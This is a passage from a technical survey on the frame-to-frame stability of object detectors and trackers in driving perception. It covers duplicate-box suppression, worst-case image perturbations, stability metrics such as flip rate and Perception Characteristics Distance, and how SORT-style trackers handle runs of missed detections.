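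Duplicate removal can also turn a small change into a sudden error. Suppose a detector puts two boxes on the same car, both 36 pixels wide. One fits the car tightly and is 30 pixels high, while the other includes the shadow underneath and is 40 pixels high. Their IoU is 0.75, so non-maximum suppression with a limit of 0.5 keeps only the one with the higher score. In one frame, the tight box scores 0.71 and the tall box 0.69. In the next, the tight box scores 0.69 and the tall box 0.70. Neither score has changed by more than 0.02, but the box that is kept is now a third taller. Software that estimates distance from the box's height would place the car at 37.5 m instead of 50 m.

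The same procedure can delete the box around a real object. Suppose two cars of equal size, each 36 pixels wide, appear side by side with one partly behind the other. When their boxes are 12 pixels apart, the IoU is exactly 0.5 and the procedure keeps both. At 11 pixels the IoU is 0.53, and the procedure deletes the box with the lower score as a duplicate. Class labels can switch just as suddenly, because the detector reports the class with the highest score even if it leads by only 0.01.

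### Neighbouring frames that look alike

Shankar and colleagues measured how often such failures occur in natural video, using the frame sets that people had checked for similarity. They compared each model's accuracy on the anchor frames with its accuracy on the similar frame around each anchor that it classified worst. The median loss of accuracy among the classifiers they tested was 16 percentage points on the set from ImageNet-Vid and 10 on the set from YouTube-BoundingBoxes.

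| Classifier | ImageNet-Vid set: anchor → worst neighbour | YouTube set: anchor → worst neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet photographs | 67.5% → 52.5% | 57.0% → 43.8% |
| ResNet-50, with further training on video frames | 80.8% → 65.7% | 91.4% → 82.0% |
| CLIP, trained on over 400 million web images | 95.3% → 89.2% | 95.2% → 88.5% |

Further training on video frames made the ResNet-50 much more accurate, but the drop in accuracy stayed at about 15 points on the ImageNet-Vid set and shrank from 13.2 to 9.4 points on the YouTube set. Gaps in the training data are therefore only part of the cause. Shankar and colleagues also considered whether video compression artefacts might be responsible. They tested classifiers trained with added noise, blur or compression damage, and these lost about as much accuracy as the others.

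Three detectors tested on the ImageNet-Vid set also lost accuracy. The best detector's mAP fell from 79.4 to 63.7, and the other two lost 14.0 and 12.5 points. The detectors mislabeled some objects, for example labeling a fox as a sheep in a nearby frame, and they also misplaced boxes. Scored on localization alone, they still lost between 10.6 and 12.4 points.

A model counts as failing on an anchor if it fails on any one of about 20 similar neighbours, so these figures do not mean that it fails on 16% of frames. If a classifier made independent errors on 1% of frames, it would have an 18% chance of at least one error in 20 frames. Real errors cluster, so the calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows how a model with good average accuracy can fail somewhere within a third of a second. All these models are several years old, and few of the videos show traffic.

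### A one-pixel shift on driving data

More recently, *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on saving computation in driving perception, tested whether shifting the input by one pixel changes the action a driving pipeline chooses. The pipeline runs the detector YOLOv8s on the front camera's picture, resized to 960 pixels on its longer side, and estimates the objects' distances and closing speeds. A simple controller then chooses whether to keep speed, slow down or brake hard. After the shift, the pipeline chose the same action as before on 98.7% to 99.2% of frames, depending on the dataset.

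This figure measures agreement between actions, not how many detections changed, because a car that disappears far from the vehicle's path has no effect on the controller. The action can also change without any object disappearing. The controller slows the vehicle if stopping short of an object requires braking at 1 m/s² or more. In the simplest case, a vehicle moving at 10 m/s toward a stationary object, the threshold is 50 m, so the controller starts to slow the vehicle when the estimated distance changes from 50.5 m to 49.5 m.

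The action changed on only about 1% of frames, partly because between 76% and 90% of the frames required no braking, which makes agreement easy. At 30 frames a second, the rate in one of the datasets, 1% is still one changed action every three or four seconds on average, although the changes probably cluster around moments when the controller is already close to a limit.

In the same paper, giving the detector the same frames at 1,280 pixels instead of 960 changed the action on 1.7% to 3.8% of frames. In these cases, the annotations supported the larger picture's action only 52% to 56% of the time and the smaller picture's 37% to 43% of the time. This suggests that lost detail is not the only problem, because otherwise the larger picture should almost always have been right. Reducing the picture to 512 pixels changed the action on 2.0% of daytime frames and 4.6% of night frames in nuScenes,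 so detections in the dark seem to have less margin.

To save computation, Pham Cong and colleagues also run the detector on parts of the picture, cut along its 32-pixel grid so that it processes the same pixels as in the whole frame. Even so, only 63% to 73% of the resulting boxes matched a whole-frame box with an IoU of at least 0.9. An object's surroundings evidently affect its box too, and zooming or shifting the picture changes what surrounds an object near the edge.

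### Worst cases for bird's-eye-view detectors

Many newer detectors use transformers, networks that learn which parts of the input to combine. They may still have the sampling problem, because a convolutional network often processes the pictures first. *A Black-Box Evaluation Framework for Semantic Robustness in Bird's Eye View Detection* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, AAAI 2025) reports tests of ten models that combine pictures from several cameras into a map of the surroundings seen from above. Several of the models are transformers.

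The tests altered each camera's picture separately. One scaled and shifted it by up to 10% of its size (160 pixels in a picture 1,600 pixels wide). Another changed brightness by up to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1 (with clipping), saturation by up to 30%, and hue by up to 54°. A third added motion blur. A search program then looked for the most damaging combination in up to 2,500 trials.

The program could not use mAP as its target because mAP changes in jumps. nuScenes matches boxes by centre distance, so a box that drifts past the distance limit suddenly stops counting as a match. Wang, Zhang and colleagues instead used the distance from each real object to the nearest predicted box of the right class, capped at the limit. This distance changes smoothly as a matched box drifts, so the program can use it as a target.

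In a first test on five frames, two versions of the model PETR matched an average of 38.4 and 36.4 objects per frame. The worst scaling and shifting reduced these averages to 14.4 and 7.2. Setting every parameter to its maximum in one direction, without any search, left the first version with about 20 matches and the second with 13 or 23, depending on the direction. Much of the damage therefore did not depend on finding a rare combination of parameters.

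The main comparison used a small part of nuScenes and searched for the worst perturbation of each kind. BEVFormer, one of the transformers, can also use information from earlier frames, and the table includes versions with and without this feature.

| Model | mAP, unaltered | Worst colour change | Worst scale and shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer small | 0.189 | 0.108 | 0.085 |
| BEVFormer small, with earlier frames | 0.355 | 0.231 | 0.182 |
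| BEVFormer base | 0.319 | 0.187 | 0.131 |
| BEVFormer base, with earlier frames | 0.294 | 0.187 | 0.131 |
| PolarFormer, stronger version | 0.429 | 0.329 | 0.119 |
| BEVDet | 0.300 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

PolarFormer withstood colour changes best but lost nearly three quarters of its mAP to scaling and shifting. BEVDet scored exactly zero under every perturbation, although it had done well in earlier tests with random corruptions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training augmentation is the cause, but such uniform zeros could also indicate a technical fault.

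The scale and shift results probably combine errors in recognising objects with errors in locating them. The description suggests that the stored calibration stayed the same while the images moved. If so, a model could recognise a car perfectly and still place it too far from its true position for the detection to count as correct.

Earlier frames clearly helped the small BEVFormer, both with and without perturbations, but their benefit to the base version is less clear. Wang, Zhang and colleagues write that earlier frames improved the base version on unaltered pictures. Its composite nuScenes score did rise, but its mAP fell from 0.319 to 0.294. Under the worst colour change and the worst scale and shift, its mAP was the same with and without earlier frames. The comparison also favours the variants that use earlier frames, because the program searched for perturbations that harmed the variants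 without them and then reused the same perturbed pictures.

A further test covered all 150 scenes of the nuScenes validation set, each about 40 frames long. To save computation, the program searched for a perturbation only on the first and 21st frames of each scene and applied each one unchanged to the frames that followed. At nuScenes' two annotated frames a second, each perturbation lasted about ten seconds. The test did not cover gradual change, because the perturbation stayed fixed except for one abrupt switch in the middle of the scene.

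Without earlier frames, the small BEVFormer's mAP fell from 0.132 to 0.007 under colour changes and to 0.006 under scaling and shifting. With earlier frames, it fell from 0.370 to 0.267 and 0.181, respectively. Wang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the drop is notably smaller with earlier frames. For scaling and shifting, this is true only in relative terms, since the version with earlier frames lost 0.189 mAP and the version without them lost 0.126. Oddly, reused perturbations eliminated almost all detections in the version without earlier frames, although perturbations fitted to individual frames had left it with an mAP of 0.085 in the main comparison.

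The earlier frames in this test were also altered, so the model had no clean view of the scene to use. In a ramp, the earlier frames would be less altered than the current one. That might help the model keep detecting an object, or it might make the object's old and new positions harder to reconcile.

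## How prediction stability is measured

The tests of bird's-eye-view detectors scored each frame against its annotations. The resulting mAP figures show how much altering the images reduced accuracy, but not whether detections appeared or disappeared between frames. Detecting this requires comparing each frame's predictions with those from the previous frame, and the simplest comparison uses only class labels.

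### Counting label flips

For ImageNet-P, Hendrycks and Dietterich used flip probability. In m sequences of n frames each, there are m(n − 1) pairs of neighbouring frames, so:

FP = pairs with different labels / (m(n − 1))

Suppose three classifiers label the same car in a ten-frame clip, with C for "car" and T for "truck".

| Classifier | Labels in frames 1 to 10 | Accuracy | Flips | Flip probability |
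|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors | C C C T C C T T C C | 70% | 4 in 9 transitions | 0.44 |
| Errors at the end | C C C C C C C T T T | 70% | 1 in 9 transitions | 0.11 |
| Always wrong | T T T T T T T T T T | 0% | 0 in 9 transitions | 0 |

The first two classifiers have the same accuracy but different flip probabilities. The third makes the same wrong prediction throughout, so its flip probability is zero, a perfect score. A low flip probability therefore means little unless the tester also reports accuracy. Flip probability also doesn't show which errors matter most. The second classifier flips only once, but it is still wrong when the clip ends, which may be when the vehicle has to act.

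Flip probability needs no annotations as long as the tester knows that the object stays the same throughout the sequence. The value depends on the frame rate. A label that flips twice a second gives a flip probability of 0.2 at 10 frames per second and about 0.07 at 30.

For their two noise sequences, Hendrycks and Dietterich compare every frame with the first one instead of the previous one, because the order of the frames has no meaning. By that rule, the first two classifiers in the table would both score 3 in 9.

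Some perturbations cause more flips than others in almost any model. To allow for this, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's flip probability for each perturbation by that of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They call the result the flip rate and its average over all perturbations the mean flip rate. If a model flips on 2% of pairs when brightness changes and AlexNet flips on 4%, the model's flip rate for brightness is 0.5. If both flip on 8% of pairs when the picture shifts, the model's flip rate for shifts is 1, and the mean of the two rates is 0.75.

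*A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) gives the same formula with an unspecified baseline model in place of AlexNet. Mean flip rates are comparable only if they use the same baseline and perturbations. Because the mean flip rate is a ratio, it also doesn't show how often the label flips.

A model's scores can change a lot without changing its top label. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also measure the top-5 distance, which is how far the five highest-ranked classes move up or down the ranking between frames. If "car" and "truck" swap first and second place, the distance is 2. They compare rankings rather than class probabilities because models differ in how well their probabilities are calibrated.

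### Label consistency along a track

A traffic scene contains many objects, so the tester first has to work out which labels belong to the same one. Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, use tracks for this. Their system, Edge-TSR, recognises traffic signs in night-time video from Indian roads. One network finds the signs, a tracker links the detections of each sign over time, and a second network assigns each sign to one of 41 classes. For a track with L observations:

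label consistency = neighbouring pairs with the same label / (L − 1)

Mishra and colleagues average this over all tracks with at least five observations. They call 1 minus the consistency the flip rate, but unlike Hendrycks and Dietterich's flip rate, it doesn't use a baseline model.

Averaging over tracks gives short and long tracks the same weight. Suppose a track of five observations and a track of 101 each contain two flips. Their consistencies are 0.50 and 0.98, which average 0.74. Pooling all 104 pairs instead gives 0.96.

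More consistent predictions can be less accurate, as Mishra and colleagues found when they removed parts of the label smoothing in Edge-TSR. One reduced version kept the first label that the classifier gave with high confidence. Another used a majority vote over the latest five observations and never locked the label. The first version was more consistent (98.76% against 97.77%) but less accurate (62.64% against 65.17%), because it also kept wrong labels.

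The tracker also affects the result. If it starts a new track whenever the class changes, every track is perfectly consistent. Edge-TSR avoids this because its detector does not distinguish classes of sign. However, leaving out tracks with fewer than five observations excludes objects that the detector found only briefly, and these may be the least stable. Edge-TSR also runs its networks on only every third frame and repeats the last label in between. If the repeated labels count as observations, which the published definition does not specify, two of every three pairs cannot contain a flip.

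A frame-level test scores each frame separately, even when it is run on video, so it doesn't measure stability. Mishra and colleagues tested three earlier models on still images and then on video from the same recordings, and each model's mAP fell by between 20 and 30 percentage points. The model with the best score on the images fell from 94.5% to 65.7%. The video test included every frame, while the image set left out frames with severe glare or motion blur. The drop therefore probably reflects harder frames, and it doesn't show how often detections flickered.

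### Jitter in the box

A label can stay the same while the box around the object jumps about. Box jitter is variation in a box's centre, size or shape that the object's own movement in the image does not explain. Zhang and Wang (2016), in *On The Stability of Video Detection and Tracking*, were concerned about it because some driver-assistance systems estimate the time to collision from how fast a box grows:

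time to collision = time between frames / (growth factor − 1)

For the approaching car whose box grows from 30 to about 30.6 pixels tall in a twentieth of a second, the formula gives 2.45 seconds. If the second box is one pixel too tall, the result is 0.93 seconds. If it is one pixel too short, the car appears to be moving away.

Zhang and Wang divide instability into three errors. Each is an average over all the real objects in a video, and calculating them requires annotated boxes that show which object is which from frame to frame.

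The fragment error covers detections that appear and disappear:

fragment error = average of f / (t − 1)

Here t is the number of frames in which the object is present, and f is the number of times it changes between detected and missed. Detectors A and B each missed a car in ten out of 100 frames. If detector A's misses are all isolated and none falls in the first or last frame, it has 20 changes in 99 transitions and a fragment error of 0.20. Detector B missed ten frames in a row, so it has two changes and an error of 0.02. By this measure B is ten times as stable, although it left the vehicle without a detection for half a second. A detector that never finds the car has a fragment error of zero.

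The centre error measures how much the box moves around relative to the true box. Using p for the predicted box, g for the true one, x and y for the centre, and w and h for width and height:

eₓ = (xₚ − x_g) / w_g and e_y = (yₚ − y_g) / h_g

centre error = average of std(eₓ) + std(e_y)

The standard deviation, std, is taken over the frames in which the detector found the object. The scale and ratio error does the same for the box's size and shape:

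eₛ = √(wₚhₚ / (w_g h_g)) and eᵣ = (wₚ/hₚ) / (w_g/h_g)

scale and ratio error = average of std(eₛ) + std(eᵣ)

If a detector alternates between a tight box of 36 by 30 pixels and a box of 36 by 40 that includes the car's shadow, the centre moves up and down by 5 pixels, which gives a centre error of 0.083. The scale and ratio error is 0.20, the sum of 0.077 for scale and 0.125 for ratio.

A constant offset does not add to the centre error. A box that is always 9 pixels too far to the right on a car 36 pixels wide has an IoU of only 0.6, but its centre error is zero. A box on the same car that alternates between 1.8 pixels too far left and 1.8 pixels too far right has an IoU of 0.90 in every frame, but its centre error is 0.05. Zhang and Wang intended this, because a constant offset already lowers the accuracy score.

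The standard deviation also ignores the order of the frames, which matters more in studies of gradual change. Suppose one box is 1 pixel too far left for five frames and then 1 pixel too far right for five, while another alternates between the same two positions for ten frames. Both have the same centre error, although the first jumps once and the second jumps nine times. A tester can distinguish them by averaging the size of the change in eₓ from each frame to the next, which is nine times as large for the second box.

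To get a single score, Zhang and Wang add the three errors and average the sum over a range of confidence thresholds and IoU limits. The sum gives the errors equal weight, though there is no particular reason why a given amount of flicker should count the same as a given amount of jitter. The score also leaves out detections that match no real object, so flickering false alarms do not affect it.

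Zhang and Wang tested two detectors, each with eight ways of processing the boxes, on 16 videos of street scenes and traffic. All three errors correlated relatively weakly with accuracy. Of the three, the centre error and the scale and ratio error correlated most closely with each other. The detectors are now old, but the result agrees with the later one from Wang, Meng and colleagues for 3D detectors.

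If a system does not output tracks, Zhang and Wang match its boxes to the real objects in each frame. The resulting sequence can combine boxes that a tracker would assign to different tracks. *Integrated Object Detection and Tracking with Tracklet-Conditioned Detection* (2018) instead picks the system's best-matching track for each real object and computes the errors on that track.

### Stability of outputs that are not labels

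Some networks output a number for every pixel, such as its distance from the camera. The number changes slightly in almost every frame, so counting flips makes no sense. Dutson, Labiosa and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Video Models*, who developed add-on networks to steady existing image models, give definitions that work for any output as long as there is a way to measure the distance δ between two outputs:

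stability: S = −E[Σ δ(f(xₜ), f(xₜ₊₁))]

corruption robustness: R_c = −E[Σ δ(f(εₜ(xₜ)), yₜ)]

corruption stability: S_c = −E[Σ δ(f(εₜ(xₜ)), f(εₜ₊₁(xₜ₊₁)))]

Here xₜ is frame t, f is the network, yₜ is the correct output and εₜ is the alteration applied to that frame. The sum runs over the clip, and E is the average over clips and any alterations. Because of the minus sign, higher values are better, and the best possible value is zero. Values are comparable only between clips of equal length, because each extra pair of frames adds a term to the sum.

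Stability describes the network's output on unaltered video, and corruption stability describes its output on altered video. Only corruption robustness requires the output to be correct. The alteration εₜ can differ from frame to frame, so the definition covers gradual changes, such as darkening frame t to 1 − 0.01t of its original brightness. Dutson and colleagues used other alterations, such as random noise, blanked-out patches, and simulated rain and snow.

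Suppose three networks each estimate the distance to a car in three frames, while the true distance falls from 50 m to 49 m to 48 m.

| Network | Estimates | Total error | Total change between frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50, 49, 48 | 0 | 2 |
| Frozen | 50, 50, 50 | 3 | 0 |
| Jumping | 51, 48, 49 | 3 | 4 |

The frozen network has the best stability score, 0, even though its predictions don't reflect that the car is getting closer. The correct network scores lower, at −2, because its predictions change with the distance.

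Anyone who trains a network to be stable must therefore limit the weight given to stability. Dutson and colleagues minimise the sum of the total error and λ times the total change. They prove that if λ is below 1/2, the correct output always has the lowest sum. If λ is larger than the number of frames minus one, repeating the first output for the whole clip gives the lowest sum. The proofs apply only to certain kinds of distance δ. With λ = 0.4, the correct network in the table has a sum of 0.8 and the frozen one has a sum of 3. With λ = 2.1, the correct network's sum rises to 4.2, while the frozen one's stays at 3. When they trained on eight-frame clips with λ = 8, the output stopped changing.

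The same alterations can also affect error and instability differently. Dutson and colleagues ran a depth network on simulated indoor video and blanked out either a tenth of the small patches in each frame or a tenth of the frames entirely. The network's average relative error was slightly higher with missing patches (0.070 against 0.065), but its instability was higher with missing frames (14.2 against 9.9).

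### Subtracting the motion

As the distance example shows, a tester should subtract the changes that the scene requires before judging how stable a prediction is. Otherwise, a prediction that lags behind the scene looks more stable than a correct one.

For boxes, the annotations provide the expected change. Suppose a car is 60 pixels high at 25 m and 62.5 pixels high one frame later, at 24 m. If the predicted box grows by 5 pixels, from 58 to 63, only 2.6 of those pixels count as jitter, because a box growing in proportion to the car would have reached 58 × 62.5/60 = 60.4 pixels. The errors defined by Zhang and Wang already include this correction, because they measure each box relative to the true box in the same frame.

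If a test adds digital zoom or shift to a clip, the tester can reverse it in the predicted boxes before comparing them. If the clip already contains motion, this removes only the added motion, so the tester needs to compare the result with the one from the unaltered clip.

Some networks assign a class to every pixel, such as road, building or vegetation. To measure their stability, the tester needs to know where each point in the scene appears in the next frame. The tester can calculate this if the distance to the point and the movement of the camera are known. For example, if a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a point 50 m ahead appears 100 pixels to the right of the picture's centre, the point is 50 × 100/1,000 = 5 m to the right of the camera's axis. After the camera moves 1 m forward, the point appears 1,000 × 5/49 ≈ 102 pixels from the centre. The tester then compares the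 label 100 pixels to the right of the centre in the first frame with the label 102 pixels to the right in the second.

In *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion*, Jamwal (2026) measured the effect of correcting for camera motion in drone video. Across five scenes, an average of 30.25% of labels changed at the same pixel position between successive sampled frames. After geometric alignment, based on 1.189 million pairs of matching points, the figure was 26.24%. Camera motion therefore accounted for about 4 percentage points, or roughly an eighth of the apparent flicker.

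The share could be quite different in driving, because a car's camera usually faces forward along the road and Jamwal's analysis concentrates on scenes where little moves. Three of his five scenes also had usable distance data for only about 5% of the picture. The network may not cause all of the remaining 26%, since errors in the distance data or in the camera's position can pair up the wrong points. When other vehicles are moving, the tester has to follow each one as well as correct for the camera's own motion.

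Jamwal also divided the scenes into cubes 20 cm wide and calculated what share of the labels in each cube matched its most common label. The average was 0.957, but this is weak evidence of stability because the network had labelled each cube in only 1.51 frames on average, and labels from a single frame often all match. This is a good reason to require a minimum number of observations, as Mishra and colleagues do for their tracks, even though the requirement hides the briefest detections.

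### Perception Characteristics Distance

The measures so far summarise a whole clip in one number. But detection usually becomes more reliable as the object gets closer, and engineers designing a braking system need to know from what distance it can rely on the detector. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2025; presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026) proposes a measure of this distance in metres.

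The measure starts from a score y for each frame, which is the detector's confidence multiplied by the IoU of its box with the true box. A confident detection in the wrong place therefore has a low score, as does a well-placed box with low confidence. The Perception Characteristics Distance (PCD) is:

PCD = the largest distance x at which P(y > y₀) > p₀

The quality limit y₀ is the score a detection must exceed, and the probability limit p₀ is how likely the detector must be to exceed that score at a given distance. With y₀ = 0.5 and p₀ = 0.9, for example, the PCD is the largest distance at which the score has a better than 90% chance of exceeding 0.5.

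A detector produces only one score at each recorded distance, so this probability has to be estimated. Jiang and colleagues first fit a smooth curve through the scores to estimate the mean at each distance. They then use a statistical test to find distances at which the spread around the curve changes, and split the approach there. They repeat the test on each part until it finds no further change. Within each part, they assume that the scores follow a normal distribution around the curve with a constant spread, which gives the probability of exceeding y₀. For the detector Grounding DINO in clear daylight, the test found changes in spread at about 29 m and 155 m.

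The choice of p₀ determines whether fluctuation shortens or lengthens the PCD. The next table shows an invented example with y₀ = 0.5.

| Distance | Steady detector | Fluctuating detector |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | mean 0.60, spread 0.05: 98% of scores above 0.5 | mean 0.65, spread 0.20: 77% of scores above 0.5 |
| 80 m | mean 0.45, spread 0.05: 16% of scores above 0.5 | mean 0.45, spread 0.20: 40% of scores above 0.5 |

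With p₀ = 0.9, only the steady detector qualifies at 60 m. With p₀ = 0.3, only the fluctuating detector qualifies at 80 m, because its mean score is below 0.5 but its scores often exceed 0.5 by chance. With p₀ = 0.5, the spread makes no difference, since more than half of a normal distribution lies above a score of 0.5 exactly when its mean does. A tester who wants the PCD to reflect stability should therefore set p₀ well above 0.5. Jiang and colleagues plot their examples with p₀ at 0.5 or 0.3.

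The PCD paper suggests setting p₀ between 0.1 and 0.3 for emergency braking, so that the system reacts early to pedestrians. This may suit a system that brakes after a single detection. But with p₀ = 0.3, the detector can fall short of the quality limit in almost 70% of frames at the distance reported as reliable.

Taking the largest distance can also hide failures at shorter distances. If a detector meets the rule up to 60 m, fails between 60 m and 80 m, and meets it again from 80 m to 90 m, its PCD is 90 m. Confidence dipped this way in the simulated approach to a half-hidden stop sign. For safety, the distance up to which the detector never fails the rule would be more useful.

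#### The SensorRainFall data

Jiang and colleagues collected their data on a test track in Virginia where towers produce artificial rain. A vehicle with a camera drove towards a red saloon car and a dummy pedestrian in clear daylight, in rain by day, in rain at night, and in rain at night under streetlights. The 1,231 annotated images cover distances from 4 m to 250 m. With roughly 300 images per condition, neighbouring images were usually taken less than a metre apart, so the data contain a real gradual change in scale.

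The paper gives the rainfall as 64 mm an hour, while its supplement gives 20 and 40 mm an hour. The dummy wore a plastic poncho in every run, which made it easier to see. Because the tests used only one car and one dummy, a model's results may partly reflect how well it recognises those particular objects.

The comparison covers five object detectors and five models that outline objects pixel by pixel, none trained on these data. For each image, Jiang and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring prediction of the correct class, regardless of its confidence. Other false detections therefore did not affect the PCD.

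#### How the rankings differ

To compare models without choosing particular limits, Jiang and colleagues average the PCD over a range of values for y₀ and p₀. In 11 of their 16 experiments, models with a high average PCD generally also had high average precision. The clearest disagreement was between two detectors looking for the car on a rainy night. The complete results in the supplement to *Perception Characteristics Distance* include these figures:

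| Detector | Average PCD | Average precision, IoU limits 0.5 to 0.95 | Mean of IoU × confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLIP | 37.3 m | 0.133 | 0.182 |
| Grounding DINO | 29.6 m | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| YOLOX | 23.8 m | 0.106 | 0.102 |
| DyHead | 21.5 m | 0.144 | 0.121 |
| Deformable DETR | 3.8 m | 0.056 | 0.021 |

DyHead ranks first in average precision but fourth in average PCD, where GLIP ranks first. Jiang and colleagues explain that GLIP's scores were higher and varied less, and that the stretch at long range where it failed to detect the car at all was shorter.

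Part of the difference may come from how the models' confidences are scaled. Halving all of a detector's confidences would not change its average precision, which uses confidence only to rank detections, but it would halve every score y and shorten the average PCD. A detector that is too confident therefore has an advantage. Hendrycks and Dietterich avoided this problem by not using probabilities.

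Averaging over p₀ also removes much of the effect of fluctuation, because fluctuation shortens the PCD at high values of p₀ and lengthens it at low ones. The result is close to the mean score over the whole approach multiplied by the greatest distance. In clear daylight, for example, where the greatest distance is 214 m, this product for the car is within 2% of the average PCD for four of the five detectors and within 9% for the fifth. On the rainy night the two figures differ by 7% to 40%, but they rank the detectors in the same order except that DyHead and YOLOX swap places. The average PCD therefore mainly measures how good and how confident detections are over distance, and a single PCD with a high p₀ is a better measure of stability.

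Another of the paper's examples is less convincing. For the pedestrian in clear daylight, Mask2Former ranks below ConvNeXt-V2 in average precision but above it in average PCD, by only 10 cm (23.55 m versus 23.45 m).

An advantage of the PCD is that an engineer can compare it with a braking distance. Deformable DETR had the best average PCD of the five detectors for the car in clear daylight, at 105 m, and the worst on the rainy night, at under 4 m. Its average precision also fell sharply, from 0.511 to 0.056, but average precision does not translate into a distance.

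### What each measure detects and misses

All of these measures describe the predictions, not whether the steering jitters as a result. They also don't directly cover mistaken identities, which testers measure with identity switches and the tracking score HOTA, or late first detections, which they measure with detection delay.

| Measure | What the tester needs | What it detects | What it misses |
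|---|---|---|---|
| Flip probability | Labels for one object or picture over time | Labels that change between neighbouring frames | Labels that stay wrong; changes in score below the top label |
| Mean flip rate | Flip probabilities for the model and a baseline | More or fewer flips than the baseline over several perturbations | How often the label actually flips; labels that stay wrong |
| Label consistency | Tracks with a label for each observation | Label changes on the same object in traffic | Labels that stay wrong; very short tracks; flips that start a new track |
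| Fragment error | Annotated tracks | Detections that repeatedly disappear and return | The length of a gap; objects that the detector never finds |
| Centre error, scale and ratio error | Annotated tracks | Variation in a box's position, size and shape | Constant offsets; the difference between slow drift and rapid jitter |
| Stability and corruption stability | Outputs for neighbouring frames and a distance between them | Any change in the output, on unaltered or altered video | Whether the change was correct; frozen outputs |
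| Pixel flicker after alignment | Distance data and camera positions | Changes in the label of the same point in the scene | Labels that stay wrong; moving objects, unless the tester follows them separately |
| Perception Characteristics Distance | Annotated boxes and distances over an approach | The distance at which detections stop meeting a chosen rule | Most false alarms; the order of misses; failures closer than the reported distance |

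## Lost tracks, occlusion and late detection

The tracker, which sits between the detector and the planner, can either bridge the detector's misses or prolong them, depending mainly on how many occur in a row.

### What the tracker does in each frame

Many trackers build on SORT, a deliberately simple design that Bewley, Ge and colleagues introduced in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* (2016). For each object, it stores seven numbers:

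x = (u, v, s, r, u̇, v̇, ṡ)

Here u and v are the coordinates of the box's centre, s is the box's area and r is the ratio of its width to its height. The dotted values are the rates at which u, v and s change from frame to frame.

In each new frame, the tracker first predicts where every object should be by adding the object's movement per frame to its previous position. If a car's centre was at pixel 500 and has been moving right by 2 pixels per frame, the prediction is 502.

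The tracker then computes the IoU between each predicted box and each new detection. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total IoU, and the tracker rejects any pair whose IoU is below a minimum. If the car's box is 36 pixels wide and the detector places it at 503, the predicted and detected boxes share 35 of the 37 pixels they span together, an IoU of 0.95, so they match.

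A Kalman filter updates the track by averaging the prediction and the detection, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. With equal weights, the car's centre becomes 502.5, and the filter also raises its speed estimate slightly. If no detection matches, the tracker keeps the prediction as it is.

A detection that matches no existing track starts a new one. One box gives no information about motion, so SORT sets the new track's speed to zero and marks that speed as highly uncertain. The track must match further detections before it is confirmed, which keeps single false alarms out of the output. In the baseline tracker in *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking* (Yang, Shim and colleagues, 2026), confirmed tracks are matched to detections first, and unconfirmed tracks are matched to the remaining detections.

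*Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric* (2017), which extends SORT, describes a tracker that counts the frames since each track's last match. When the count passes a set limit, the tracker deletes the track.

Trackers have no standard limit on how many frames an object can go undetected before its track is deleted. Bewley and colleagues set the limit to one frame. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites a recommendation to delete a track after two seconds of misses and confirm a new one after a fifth of a second of hits, which at 30 frames a second means 60 misses and 6 hits.

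### Ten misses in a row and ten scattered misses

Detectors A and B from the earlier example each miss a car in 10 of 100 frames. A misses single frames scattered over the clip, and B misses 10 frames in a row. Each now feeds a tracker that deletes a track at the fifth consecutive miss and confirms a new one at the third hit. While a confirmed track has no match, the tracker reports the track's predicted position. The car already has a confirmed track when the clip begins.

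With detector A, the counter reaches one and returns to zero ten times. The track survives, and the car is in the tracker's output in all 100 frames. If detector B's block covers frames 41 to 50, the result is different:

| Frames | Detector B | Tracker | Car in the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | Finds the car | Updates the track | Yes |
| 41–44 | Misses 1 to 4 | Reports the predicted position | Yes |
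| 45–50 | Misses 5 to 10 | Deletes the track in frame 45 | No |
| 51–52 | Finds the car twice | Starts a new, unconfirmed track | No |
| 53–100 | Finds the car | Confirms the new track in frame 53 | Yes, as a new object |

The car is missing from the output for eight frames, although the detector has already found it again in the last two. At 20 frames a second, eight frames last 0.4 seconds, and at a closing speed of 20 m/s the vehicle gets 8 m closer to the car in that time. The tracker also has to estimate the car's speed from scratch for the new track, and an estimate based on three boxes is sensitive to even a pixel of jitter.

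For a block of b misses, deletion at miss D and confirmation at hit C, the number of frames without the car is:

missing frames = b − D + C, if b is at least D, and otherwise 0

The tracker adds its own threshold. It keeps the car through four consecutive missed detections, but five in a row remove the car for three frames.

Other limits can reverse the comparison between the two detectors. If the tracker deletes a track at the first miss, as in SORT, and still needs three hits to confirm one, each isolated miss removes the car for three frames. Detector A's ten misses remove it for 30 frames if they are far enough apart, and detector B's block of misses removes it for 12. With the limits that Jia and colleagues cite, the tracker keeps the car with either detector, but it may go on reporting a car for up to two seconds after the car has turned off the road.

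The result also depends on whether the tracker reports predicted positions during a gap. A tracker that reports only objects matched in the current frame leaves the car out in all ten of A's misses, and in 12 frames with B.

### Why misses come in runs

If a detector had an independent 10% chance of missing a car in each frame, the chance of it missing the car in five given frames in a row would be 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. At 20 frames a second, such a run would occur about once every hour and a half. An engineer who knew only that the detector's recall was 0.9 might accept that rate.

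Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so whatever caused a miss in one frame is usually still there in the next. If a detector misses 10% of frames overall, and a miss is followed by another miss 80% of the time, the chance of five misses in a row is 0.1 × 0.8⁴, or about 1 in 24. Recall is 90% whether or not misses cluster this way.

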